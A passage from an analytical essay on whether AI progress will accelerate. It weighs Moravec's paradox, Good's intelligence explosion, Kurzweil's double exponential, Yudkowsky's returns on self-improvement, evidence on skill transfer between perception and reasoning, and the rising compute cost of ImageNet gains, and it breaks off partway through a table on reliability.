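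Narayanan thinks it is more useful to distinguish closed domains, which have fixed rules, from open ones such as law. Moravec had in mind programs that planned how to stack blocks, and these broke down on real-world problems. This is a good objection to calling reasoning a thin veneer, because reasoning in open domains needs common sense, which Moravec himself classed as hard. Narayanan's further claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth is much less secure. He concedes that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

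### Methods, hardware and money

Success at one task attracts money, which pays for researchers and faster computers that are also useful for the next task. This argument from shared tools doesn't depend on how hard reasoning is relative to perception. Moravec made a version of it for robots in a 2000 essay. A good robot vacuum cleaner would create a mass market, competition would bring in more investment, and capability, sales and manufacturing quality would rise together in a "mutually reinforcing spiral".

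Image recognition is a reasonable example of the first part of this argument. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but the breakthrough came only when they started using GPUs, the chips that draw graphics in video games. A chip that can train an image recogniser can also train a language model. Whether the methods also carried over is an empirical question that this argument can't settle.

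Moravec also describes two times when the spiral failed to start. AI programs of the early 1960s ran on some of the most powerful computers of their day. When the promise of AI faded in the 1970s, researchers had to make do with old machines, and later they moved to smaller and cheaper ones. Between 1960 and 1990, the cost of a research computer fell from millions of dollars to a few thousand, which gave AI researchers more computers, but the power of each stayed at about 1 MIPS.

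The other failure was commercial. By the late 1980s companies had built robots that could find their way around factories using bar codes and walls. Most buyers lost interest when they learned that every new route required an expensive specialist. Customers also wanted six months between mistakes, and they rejected robots that drove into a corner or fell down the stairs after a month of flawless work. Only about ten thousand mobile robots were in use worldwide in 2000. High accuracy in a laboratory had not been enough to attract the investment that would have led to better robots.

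Shared tools can raise the pace of progress, but they don't guarantee that it keeps rising, because researchers can adopt a given chip or method only once. If returns diminish, investment would have to grow by a larger factor each year to keep progress accelerating. Anyone who predicts continued acceleration from shared tools alone has to explain where that money would come from.

### Progress that feeds on itself

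The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the feedback argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

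Good's predicted date was wrong, but a delay doesn't refute his argument. A more serious problem is that he showed only that each machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the last, every machine improves on its predecessor, but the total gain never reaches 20.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops that Ray Kurzweil thinks have been at work for billions of years. First, each stage of evolution or technology supplies better tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He counts the first decade at twice the 2001 rate, the second at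 four times and the next five years at eight times, which adds up to a century of progress at the 2001 rate in 25 years.

His mathematical model covers computing. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Next he lets spending on computing grow exponentially too. Now the growth rate itself rises:

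*W*(*t*) = *W*₀ · exp[(*k*/*r*)(e^(*rt*) − 1)]

Here *k* is the initial growth rate of knowledge and *r* is the growth rate of spending. This is a double exponential, as he says, although the solution printed in his essay is different and grows more slowly.

He also fitted a double exponential to 49 calculating machines and computers of the twentieth century. His fitted formula gives these values:

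| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2050 | about 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

The usual objection to extending such a curve is that exponential growth eventually exhausts a resource it needs, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. But he argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so the S-curves together form a continuing exponential. Transistor chips were the fifth technology to sustain exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace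 these chips by 2019.

Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are some evidence that a fifth will follow, but they don't establish a law. Computing is also a favourable example to choose. Airliners got much faster when jets replaced propellers, but they fly at about the same speed today as in the 1960s because no replacement for the ordinary jet has been profitable.

We can now check Kurzweil's curve against real hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 for training AI systems, does about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for that work, and it sold for $25,000 or more. That is at most 4 × 10^13 calculations a second for $1,000, a few hundred times below Kurzweil's figure for 2023. Consumer graphics cards narrow the gap but don't close it. Computing kept getting cheaper roughly exponentially, but a double exponential requires the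 growth rate itself to keep rising, and it didn't.

The miss matters less for AI than it might seem, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary so much. Kurzweil used 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, while Erdil puts the figure between 10^14 and 10^16, so a single H100 may already be comparable. Kurzweil also said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. His preferred source of software was a detailed scan of the human brain. He also suggested, more briefly, training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature, which is closer to what happened. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, recounts that he has repeatedly said an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029.

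Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had attacked Kurzweil's argument about software with their "complexity brake." It challenges his model's assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If doubling what engineers know also makes each further discovery twice as hard, the feedback between knowledge and computing produces only linear growth, and anything faster has to come from higher spending.

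Kurzweil replied in October 2011 with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He said software had improved too, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes, which he took to mean that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

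The genome argument is better than it first looks. Erdil uses a version of it to show that genes can't set the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so most of that information must come from learning during life. An engineer might then need only the recipe for learning, not an understanding of every circuit. But even a short recipe can be hard to find, just as a six-digit safe combination can be hard to guess.

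### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tried to fill the gap in Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by asking what return a system gets from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. He has compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off fewer than one other on average and grows if it sets off more than one. In the simplest version, each unit of improvement makes possible *k* further units. If *k* is 0.5, one initial unit leads to a total of 2, including the first, and if *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

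Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that returns are good enough. Natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for millions of years, which would have been unlikely if each increase had brought much less benefit than the one before. Humans have been to the moon with brains only about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains.

Much of that difference comes from culture, however. A person who grew up alone on an island would not build a rocket, or even a decent boat. The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in a debate with Yudkowsky and colleagues that they later published as a book. He expects innovations to come from many places and spread between them, so that growth speeds up across the whole economy rather than inside one machine. Hanson could be right that there will be no sudden, local explosion even if AI makes overall progress much faster. Yudkowsky presented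 the size of the returns as an open problem, and measurements from AI research are more direct evidence about it than the skulls of our ancestors.

### How far the arguments stand alone

None of the three arguments needs the others to be true. If Moravec was wrong and reasoning is much harder than perception, money and chips from image recognition could still speed up work on reasoning, and AI systems could still help to improve AI. If Moravec was right but self-improvement brings poor returns, machines would learn to reason soon after learning to see, and progress might then slow down again. Investors might also lose interest, as they did in the 1970s, without changing how easy reasoning is or how well self-improvement works.

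The arguments for acceleration are separate, so if one is refuted, the conclusion still follows if another is sound. Evidence for one argument also doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a rise in spending on chips isn't evidence that reasoning is simple, and a program that writes good code doesn't show that perception was the hard part.

The two arguments share one piece of evidence, the short time evolution took to get from apes to people. Brooks used it to argue that reasoning is simple, and Yudkowsky used it to argue that extra intelligence brings good returns. If language and culture explain most of what happened in that period, both arguments lose support.

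The arguments also predict different things. The evolutionary argument predicts a burst of progress after machines master perception and action, but makes no prediction about what follows. The argument from shared tools predicts a faster pace for as long as investment grows. Only the argument from self-feeding progress predicts that the pace will keep rising, and it depends on AI becoming good enough at research for its help to matter.

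### LeCun and Li on learning from the senses

Two researchers still make perception central to general intelligence, but neither concludes that the hard part is over. Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks for vision and led AI research at Meta until he left to found his own company at the end of 2025, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. In talks he often compares how much data a child and a language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second to the brain. That makes about 10^14 bytes, around as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

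Comparing the number of bytes in visual data and text doesn't establish which teaches more about reasoning. People born blind reason perfectly well. Much of what reaches the eye is also redundant, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, whereas text summarizes what people found worth writing down. LeCun regards this redundancy as an advantage, since it gives a system regularities to learn from.

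LeCun expects gradual progress after a change of method, which is closer to Marcus's view that current techniques have a ceiling than to Good's explosion. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2025, he said that systems that learn models of the world might work on a small scale within three to five years, and that researchers would then have to scale them up to reach human-level AI. He also warned that generations of AI researchers had made similar promises about their latest method and been wrong.

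Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet and now runs World Labs, calls the missing ability spatial intelligence, meaning the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. In *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025), she describes the loop between perceiving and acting as the basis on which intelligence evolved, much as Brooks did. Her timetable covers applications, with creative tools already arriving, robots an ambitious medium-term goal, and the largest benefits to science taking longer. The essay gives no date for human-level general intelligence and doesn't claim that progress will keep accelerating.

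In a talk in June 2025, Li also took evolution's timetable as a sign that spatial intelligence is a harder problem than language. She noted that animals have been developing sight for roughly 540 million years, while people may have had language for only a few hundred thousand. Moravec and Brooks reasoned the same way. But Li thinks most of this harder problem is still unsolved, even though machines had passed the human score ten years earlier on the photographs she helped collect.

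## Whether gains in perception carry over to reasoning

Progress in image recognition could have improved machine reasoning in two ways. Researchers could reuse the methods and hardware, or learning to recognise images could itself make a system better at reasoning. The methods clearly did carry over, though research on translation contributed at least as much to language models. The evidence that skills carried over is weaker, and in one large set of experiments they transferred in the other direction, from written reasoning to reasoning about pictures.

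### What language models inherited

The Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics processor does many multiplications at once. The win persuaded much of the field to train this way. But Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had already reported in 2009 that graphics processors could train some networks up to 70 times faster, and speech researchers were using them before the ImageNet win. So language researchers would probably have adopted them without the win, perhaps a few years later.

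Residual connections, the shortcuts that let He and colleagues train ResNet, a 152-layer vision network, in 2015, are now in nearly every language model. GPT-3 has 96 layers with two such shortcuts in each, and a network that deep would be very hard to train without them. The idea came partly from work outside vision. The LSTM, a 1997 network for sequences, already carried information forward by adding to it. It inspired the highway network, which had shortcuts several months before ResNet did.

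Vision researchers also established the practice of training in two stages. By 2014 they routinely trained a network on ImageNet and then adjusted it for a task with few labelled pictures. In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder copied this for text. They trained a network to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, then adjusted it to classify film reviews and other texts. It needed far fewer labelled examples than a network trained from scratch. Developers still train language models this way, with a long general stage followed by shorter specialised ones.

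Attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, came from machine translation. Early translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio used attention to give the network access to every word of the source sentence. For each word it writes, the network calculates a weight for every source word and takes the weighted average, so that the most relevant words count most. Three years later, researchers at Google built a translation network called the transformer around attention. The GPT models and nearly all their rivals are transformers. Attention is useful for reasoning because a late step in a solution can draw directly on any earlier one.

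Predicting the next word was also an old idea in language research, and reinforcement learning came more from work on games and control problems than from work on photographs. In 2020 a method moved from language to vision instead, when Google researchers cut photographs into patches and fed them to a transformer as though they were words.

This history supports the argument that success at one task produces tools for the next. It doesn't show how different recognising a dog is from proving a theorem. A transformer can do either, but the two tasks require very different training.

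### One ability score for every model

Newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, from reading charts to solving equations. The method behind the ECI makes this tendency precise and shows why it doesn't imply that improvement in one skill produces improvement in the others.

Ho and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind as well as Epoch AI, give each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ. They give each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b. They then assume that

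score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is steep when the benchmark's questions are similarly hard.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models and benchmarks connect them.

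The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. It has no natural unit either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, and measured everything else against it. The published ECI uses the same method with more convenient numbers.

On the original scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it would predict 3% and 65%. The same difference in capability can therefore look like a small improvement or a breakthrough, depending on the benchmark.

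On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number per model accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores on average. A model's results on some tests therefore help to predict its results on others, which is evidence that not every high score reflects an ability specific to one test.

A correlation between scores is not evidence that one skill causes another, because the models differ in size, training data, training methods and date, usually all at once. A developer with a larger budget can buy more text, more pictures and more mathematical training, which raises every score. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age. The formula also assumes that one number is enough, so the fact that it produces one number doesn't support that assumption.

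Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data, by Greg Burnham, which found that a second number for each model explains much of the variation that the first leaves unexplained. Models that score high on this second number are strong at programming and weak at both vision and mathematics. Models can evidently program well without good vision, but the split isn't simply between vision and reasoning, since mathematics falls on the same side as vision.

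### Visual ability from text

To find out whether one skill improves another, researchers have to train the first and hold everything else fixed. Han, Tong and colleagues did this in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), with more than 100 experiments that used 500,000 hours of processor time.

They first trained language models on text alone. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numbers, and trained a small adapter between the two on a million captioned images. Finally, they trained the combined system on 3.5 million questions and instructions, about 2 million of them with images. Because the visual training was the same each time, differences between the finished systems had to come from the text. They tested the systems on 16 public benchmarks in four groups: general perception, reading text and charts in images, questions that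 need outside knowledge, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects and judging positions in space.

In one series of experiments, the researchers trained 16 models, each on a single kind of text. The models trained on code, mathematics or academic writing were among the best at the vision-centric tasks, as were those trained on text about art or food. In another series, the researchers varied the proportions of reasoning text and text describing visible things. Adding reasoning text kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the total. A small amount of text describing visible things was useful, but adding more soon made little difference.

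The obvious explanation is that a system that has learned to reason from text can apply the same steps to the information an encoder extracts from an image. In support of this, the benefit for reasoning tasks appeared with all three vision encoders tested. Removing the image questions that required reasoning from the last stage of training also did little damage, whereas removing the perception questions substantially lowered scores for general perception and chart reading. The system seems to have learned to reason about images largely from text, but it still needed training on images to perceive them.

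However, the effects are small. Across 30 mixtures containing 50% to 85% reasoning text, the average visual score ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%. When the researchers asked for explanations, raising the share of code reasoning in the text from 0% to 100% increased the share of explanations that a language model judged logically sound from 4.5% to only 9.5%.

A larger trial also fits the explanation poorly. Han and colleagues trained two models, each with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One used the mixture that had worked best for language, and the other used a mixture with more reasoning text. The second had the higher visual score, 38.6% to 37.3%. But its lead was 2.7 percentage points on general perception and 2.1 on text and charts, compared with 0.7 on knowledge questions and 0.3 on vision-centric tasks. If reasoning text mainly improves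 visual reasoning, the larger gains should have been on knowledge questions and vision-centric tasks. The second model was also better at predicting text, so it may simply have been a better language model overall.

The same study gives a reason not to read too much into a common factor. Han and colleagues compared the scores of 105 of their models, all with 3 billion parameters but trained on different text. The correlation was 0.37 between scores on the two perception-heavy groups and 0.33 between scores on the two reasoning-heavy groups. Correlations between perception and reasoning scores were very weak or slightly negative. Small models give noisy scores, which weakens any correlation, but a weak link among models of the same size is what we would expect if greater size and larger budgets cause much of the joint rise in the Epoch data.

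None of this directly tests the hope people drew from ImageNet. A direct test would train two models on the same text, add images to the training of one, and compare them on written problems. Han and colleagues studied models that learn text first because it is hard to tell what a model got from language alone when it learns from text and images together. Images aren't necessary for reasoning, though. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, accepted only text and solved most of the problems on the 2024 AIME.

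### What practice at mathematics improves

Gains may not carry over even from one kind of reasoning to another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models, most of them known for mathematics. They defined a transferability index as a model's average relative gain on other tests divided by its average relative gain on mathematics, times 100. An index of 50 means that the model gained half as much on the other tests as on mathematics, and a negative index means that it got worse on the other tests.

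Some models improved at other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions and planning, while others became worse at following instructions or answering simple questions in conversation. Training method mattered more than the model's size and design. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities more often than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

A controlled experiment then compared the two methods by training copies of the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The other attempted the problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was right.

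| Average score on four tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0% rather than 51.0% for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.

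The middle row probably overstates the carry-over, because much of the gain comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and the trained ones 65% or more. Part of that jump may come from the trained models having learned to give answers in the expected form. Without that test, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone still raised the average substantially, from 36.6% to 46.2%, while imitation raised it only to 37.5%.

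Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. On mathematics problems, the model's internal activity moved 8.5 units from its starting point after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. Reinforcement learning also tended to change the model's use of connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed its use of many words that had little to do with the task. The explanation works less well for tasks that need little reasoning. On those tasks the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, yet one model improved and the other lost more than half its score, so the amount of change can't fully explain the difference.

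Whether a skill carries over to other tasks depends on how the system acquired it as well as on what the skill is. Two models with similar mathematics scores can differ greatly in what else they can do. This supports Chollet's point that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of generality, but it also shows that training on a narrow task can produce broader improvement.

### When a reasoning test is also an eye test

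Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test abstract reasoning while requiring as little prior knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. If a green shape rotates or a row of blocks falls to the bottom, people usually see it at once. If they get the same grids as lists of numbers, they find the puzzle much harder, although the rule hasn't changed.

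In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that many failures that people attributed to poor reasoning were really failures of perception. They tested this on three sets of similar puzzles. In the ordinary condition, a model received all the images and gave an answer. In the other, a model first described each image separately, so that it couldn't compare them and discover the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. The researchers also read the answers to a sample of puzzles and classified each error by the earliest step that had gone wrong.

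| Puzzles and model | Success without descriptions | Success with descriptions | Seeing and reasoning errors without descriptions | Seeing and reasoning errors with descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8% | 20% | 39 and 5 | 24 and 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 32 and 6 | 13 and 14 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% | 32 and 6 | 25 and 7 |

The error counts are from 50 puzzles each for Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 for Bongard-LOGO.

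On ACRE, a test in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up, the weak model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% of the puzzles alone. When the stronger GPT-4o described the images and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, they solved 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. Most of the gap between the models on this test therefore came from how well they saw the images.

This is good evidence that perception was a major obstacle, but the error counts exaggerate its role. They include only the earliest error on each puzzle, so they miss any reasoning errors that would have followed a misread grid. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and the model still failed on 37 of the 50 puzzles. Describing an image can also involve some reasoning. The description "a red square above a blue line" already groups the coloured cells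 into shapes, which can be half the work of solving the puzzle. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also old models that were not trained to reason in long written steps.

Many of the language models tested on ARC never received images. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually convert the grids into text. A model that reads a grid row by row has nothing to recognise in the ordinary sense, but it has to work out which numbers are above or below one another, which a person can see by looking at the grid.

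Hu and colleagues, including Kaiming He, lead author on the ResNet paper, treated the puzzles as image processing instead. Their program places each grid on a larger canvas, at varying sizes and positions, and processes it with a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as words. This main network has only 18 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on about 400,000 pairs of grids made from 400 ARC training puzzles, and on no text. For each new puzzle, the network trains for about 70 more seconds on the puzzle's examples and on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them. The program then makes predictions from 510 different views of the grid and takes a vote among them.

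The network solved 54.5% of the puzzles on the first version of ARC, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4%. The average person solved 60.2%. Techniques borrowed from image recognition, such as treating positions as two-dimensional and training on grids of different sizes, accounted for 27.7 points of the single network's score.

This is the clearest example of methods for perception improving a score that people had treated as a measure of reasoning. It is less clear that the network reasons in general. It needed hundreds of thousands of practice pairs, which by Chollet's standard makes its skill less impressive than that of a person who has never seen such a puzzle. On the harder second version of ARC, it solved only 8.3% of the puzzles, or 11.1% as a combination, while Grok 4, a large language model, solved 16.0%. However, the network had trained only on puzzles from the first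 version. Many of those original puzzles may have required a good sense of shape and position and only a little reasoning.

### Strong reasoners that lose track of a line

Other tests show the reverse imbalance, with models doing well on college-level questions but poorly on basic perception. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 image questions that require almost no knowledge or language. They ask, for example, which line in a tangle leads to which object, how many blocks are in a stack, which piece fits a gap, or which two pictures are the same. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8%.

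Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is about four questions, and all the children came from one school, so the comparison with a particular age is rough. The gap between models and adults on the full test is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

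A model can answer college-level questions about images and still fail the BabyVision questions, partly because it doesn't always need the image. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the pictures. Knowledge and the wording of a question can make up for poor perception, and the BabyVision questions were chosen to prevent that.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they also struggle because they rely on describing what they see in words. When Gemini followed a line through a maze, it described the route as curving left, running along the bottom and then going up, but it switched to the wrong line at a crossing. People can follow the line by eye without describing it. Models did best where they could state the rule in words. One scored 70% on patterns that rotate, while none scored above 21% at counting stacked blocks, which every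 adult counted correctly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lose detail by compressing images into language. But the image generators they tested, which could draw the answer instead of describing it, solved no mazes. The generators were different models and were scored differently, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that having to answer in words is not the only problem.

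More reasoning helped a little, but neither it nor greater size was a quick substitute for good perception. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 22.2% when it worked through the problem in writing first and 19.5% when it didn't. Increasing the size of the reasoning versions from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters raised the score from 14.6% to 22.2%, though the 8-billion version did slightly worse than the smallest one.

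Newer models have since passed these scores, so the scores shouldn't be taken as a permanent limit. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC-AGI-3 score came from a setup that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The organisation that runs the test measured 62.7% with its standard setup. Either score is far beyond what the models in the BabyVision study could have managed. But as the earlier results showed, we can't tell from high scores on mathematics and games whether a model can follow a tangled line.

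### Perception first, reasoning second?

Moravec expected his robots to develop perception first and reasoning last. Language models developed in a different order. They learned from text written by people who had already done the perceiving and decided which objects and relations to mention.

When a problem isn't given as text, a model still has to perceive it correctly before it can reason its way to a solution. A model that can't follow the wires in a photograph of a circuit can't use the photograph to find a fault, however good it is at logic. Its chance of success is roughly the chance that it sees the circuit correctly times the chance that it then reasons correctly. If it sees correctly half the time and then reasons correctly 80% of the time, it solves 40% of the problems. Perfect reasoning would raise this to only 50%, while perfect perception would raise it to 80%.

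The same calculation makes progress hard to interpret. Suppose a new version of the model sees correctly 90% of the time and reasons exactly as well as before. Its score on a "reasoning" test with images rises from 40% to 72%. The whole gain comes from better perception, so it would be a mistake to read the new score as a leap in reasoning, or the old one as proof that the model could barely reason. One way to tell perception and reasoning apart is to give the same problems in words as well as in pictures, as Wang and colleagues did.

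The 2010s results are therefore poor evidence for either side's forecast about reasoning. Optimists can point to the chips, the residual connections and the two-stage training, but they can't show that learning to see helped models learn to reason. Even if some pessimists were right that researchers had used up the easy gains on perception, reasoning from text turned out to have its own methods, training data and easy gains, which work on image recognition had not used up.

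## What each further gain costs

### The price of a lower ImageNet error

The best-documented diminishing returns in AI come from the perceptual tasks of the 2010s. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image recognition and translation, and compared accuracy with computing power where the papers gave enough detail. For ImageNet they used top-1 error, the share of photographs for which a system's first guess differs from the official label. This is stricter than the top-5 error used in the original contest.

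The number of calculations a network makes per photograph rose with roughly the ninth power of performance across the 51 ImageNet systems for which it could be worked out. Performance here is one divided by the error rate, so halving the error took about 2^9, or 512, times as much computing. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the true factor could be anywhere from 128 to about 15,000.

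In theory, halving the error takes at least 16 times as much computation, rather than 512. The error of a statistical estimate shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The networks in question have more adjustable numbers than examples, so they have to grow fourfold too. Training computation depends on the product of the two, which makes it 16 times higher. Thompson and colleagues took the gap between the two figures as a sign that much better methods might exist.

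They also simulated why flexible models need so much data and computing, using 1,000 possible factors of which only 10 affected the outcome. A model given only those 10 reached a certain accuracy with 15 examples, while a model that had to consider all 1,000 needed 1,500. A standard technique that penalizes the use of many factors cut the 1,500 to 175, but it saved much less computing than data. With enough data, the flexible model still beat a model whose designer had picked one of the 10 factors wrongly.

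From 2012 to 2019, the computing power used to train leading systems grew about tenfold a year. Graphics processors had provided a one-time gain of roughly 35 times, and most of the rest came from running more chips for longer. In 2019 Google's NoisyStudent trained for six days, about as long as the Toronto network of 2012, but on about 1,000 specialised chips instead of two.

The lowest error rate in the data was 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times more computing and cost about $100 billion. In a 2021 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, they wrote that an extrapolation of recent gains would put the error rate at 5% by 2025. They didn't expect anyone to spend that much, and argued that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or progress would stall.

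The $100 billion figure is less certain than the ninth-power law. It matches a second estimate, an exponent of about 14, based on the 13 ImageNet systems whose training hardware was described in the papers. An exponent of 9 would give a factor of about 1,800 instead of 100,000. Another type of curve that fitted the data about equally well gave a factor of 10 trillion.

Later results seem to support the pessimism. The largest models had passed 90% accuracy by the time of *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study that reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models. In April 2026, the leaderboard site Codesota (2026) still ranked Google's CoCa, a model from 2022, first with 91.0%. Its 9% error rate was well above the 5% target.

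However, much of that 9% comes from flaws in the dataset. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) describes wrong labels, overlapping categories and duplicate photographs. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators relabelled 31,250 of the test photographs, from 625 categories. The official label was not among the correct ones for about 14% of them. A system that recognised every object correctly would still be marked wrong on many of these, so better recognition alone may never bring the official error down to 5%.

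EVA-02, one of the best ImageNet systems, correctly classified 96.4% of photographs that had one correct label matching the official one. Where annotators had replaced the official label with a single different one, it got only 26.8% right, presumably because it had learned from training labels with similar mistakes. Peychev, Müller and colleagues note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that top models already exceed 95% on newer sets of labels. By that more forgiving standard, the field reached the 5% error target before 2025 without anyone spending $100 billion on it.

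Object detection, where a system has to locate each object in a photograph as well as name it, gives a cleaner test. Thompson and colleagues estimated an exponent of around 50 for it, and the best system in their data had an error of 46.7%. By 2023, Co-DETR had reached an error of 34% on the same benchmark. According to the fitted curve, that improvement would have required about 8 million times more computing and cost several trillion dollars. Co-DETR has only about 300 million adjustable numbers and cost far less to train. The curve described costs under the methods of the time, and it was a poor guide to costs once the methods improved.

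### The march of nines

An average error rate gives every mistake the same weight. That is reasonable for sorting photographs but not for driving, where a car that handles 99% of junctions correctly still needs a person at the wheel.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, describes improving reliability as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. Each nine, he says, takes about the same amount of work. If one nine takes *w* units of work, reducing the failure rate to *f* takes *w* · log₁₀(1/*f*).

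| Success rate | Failures per million attempts | Failures removed by the latest nine | Total work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 2 |
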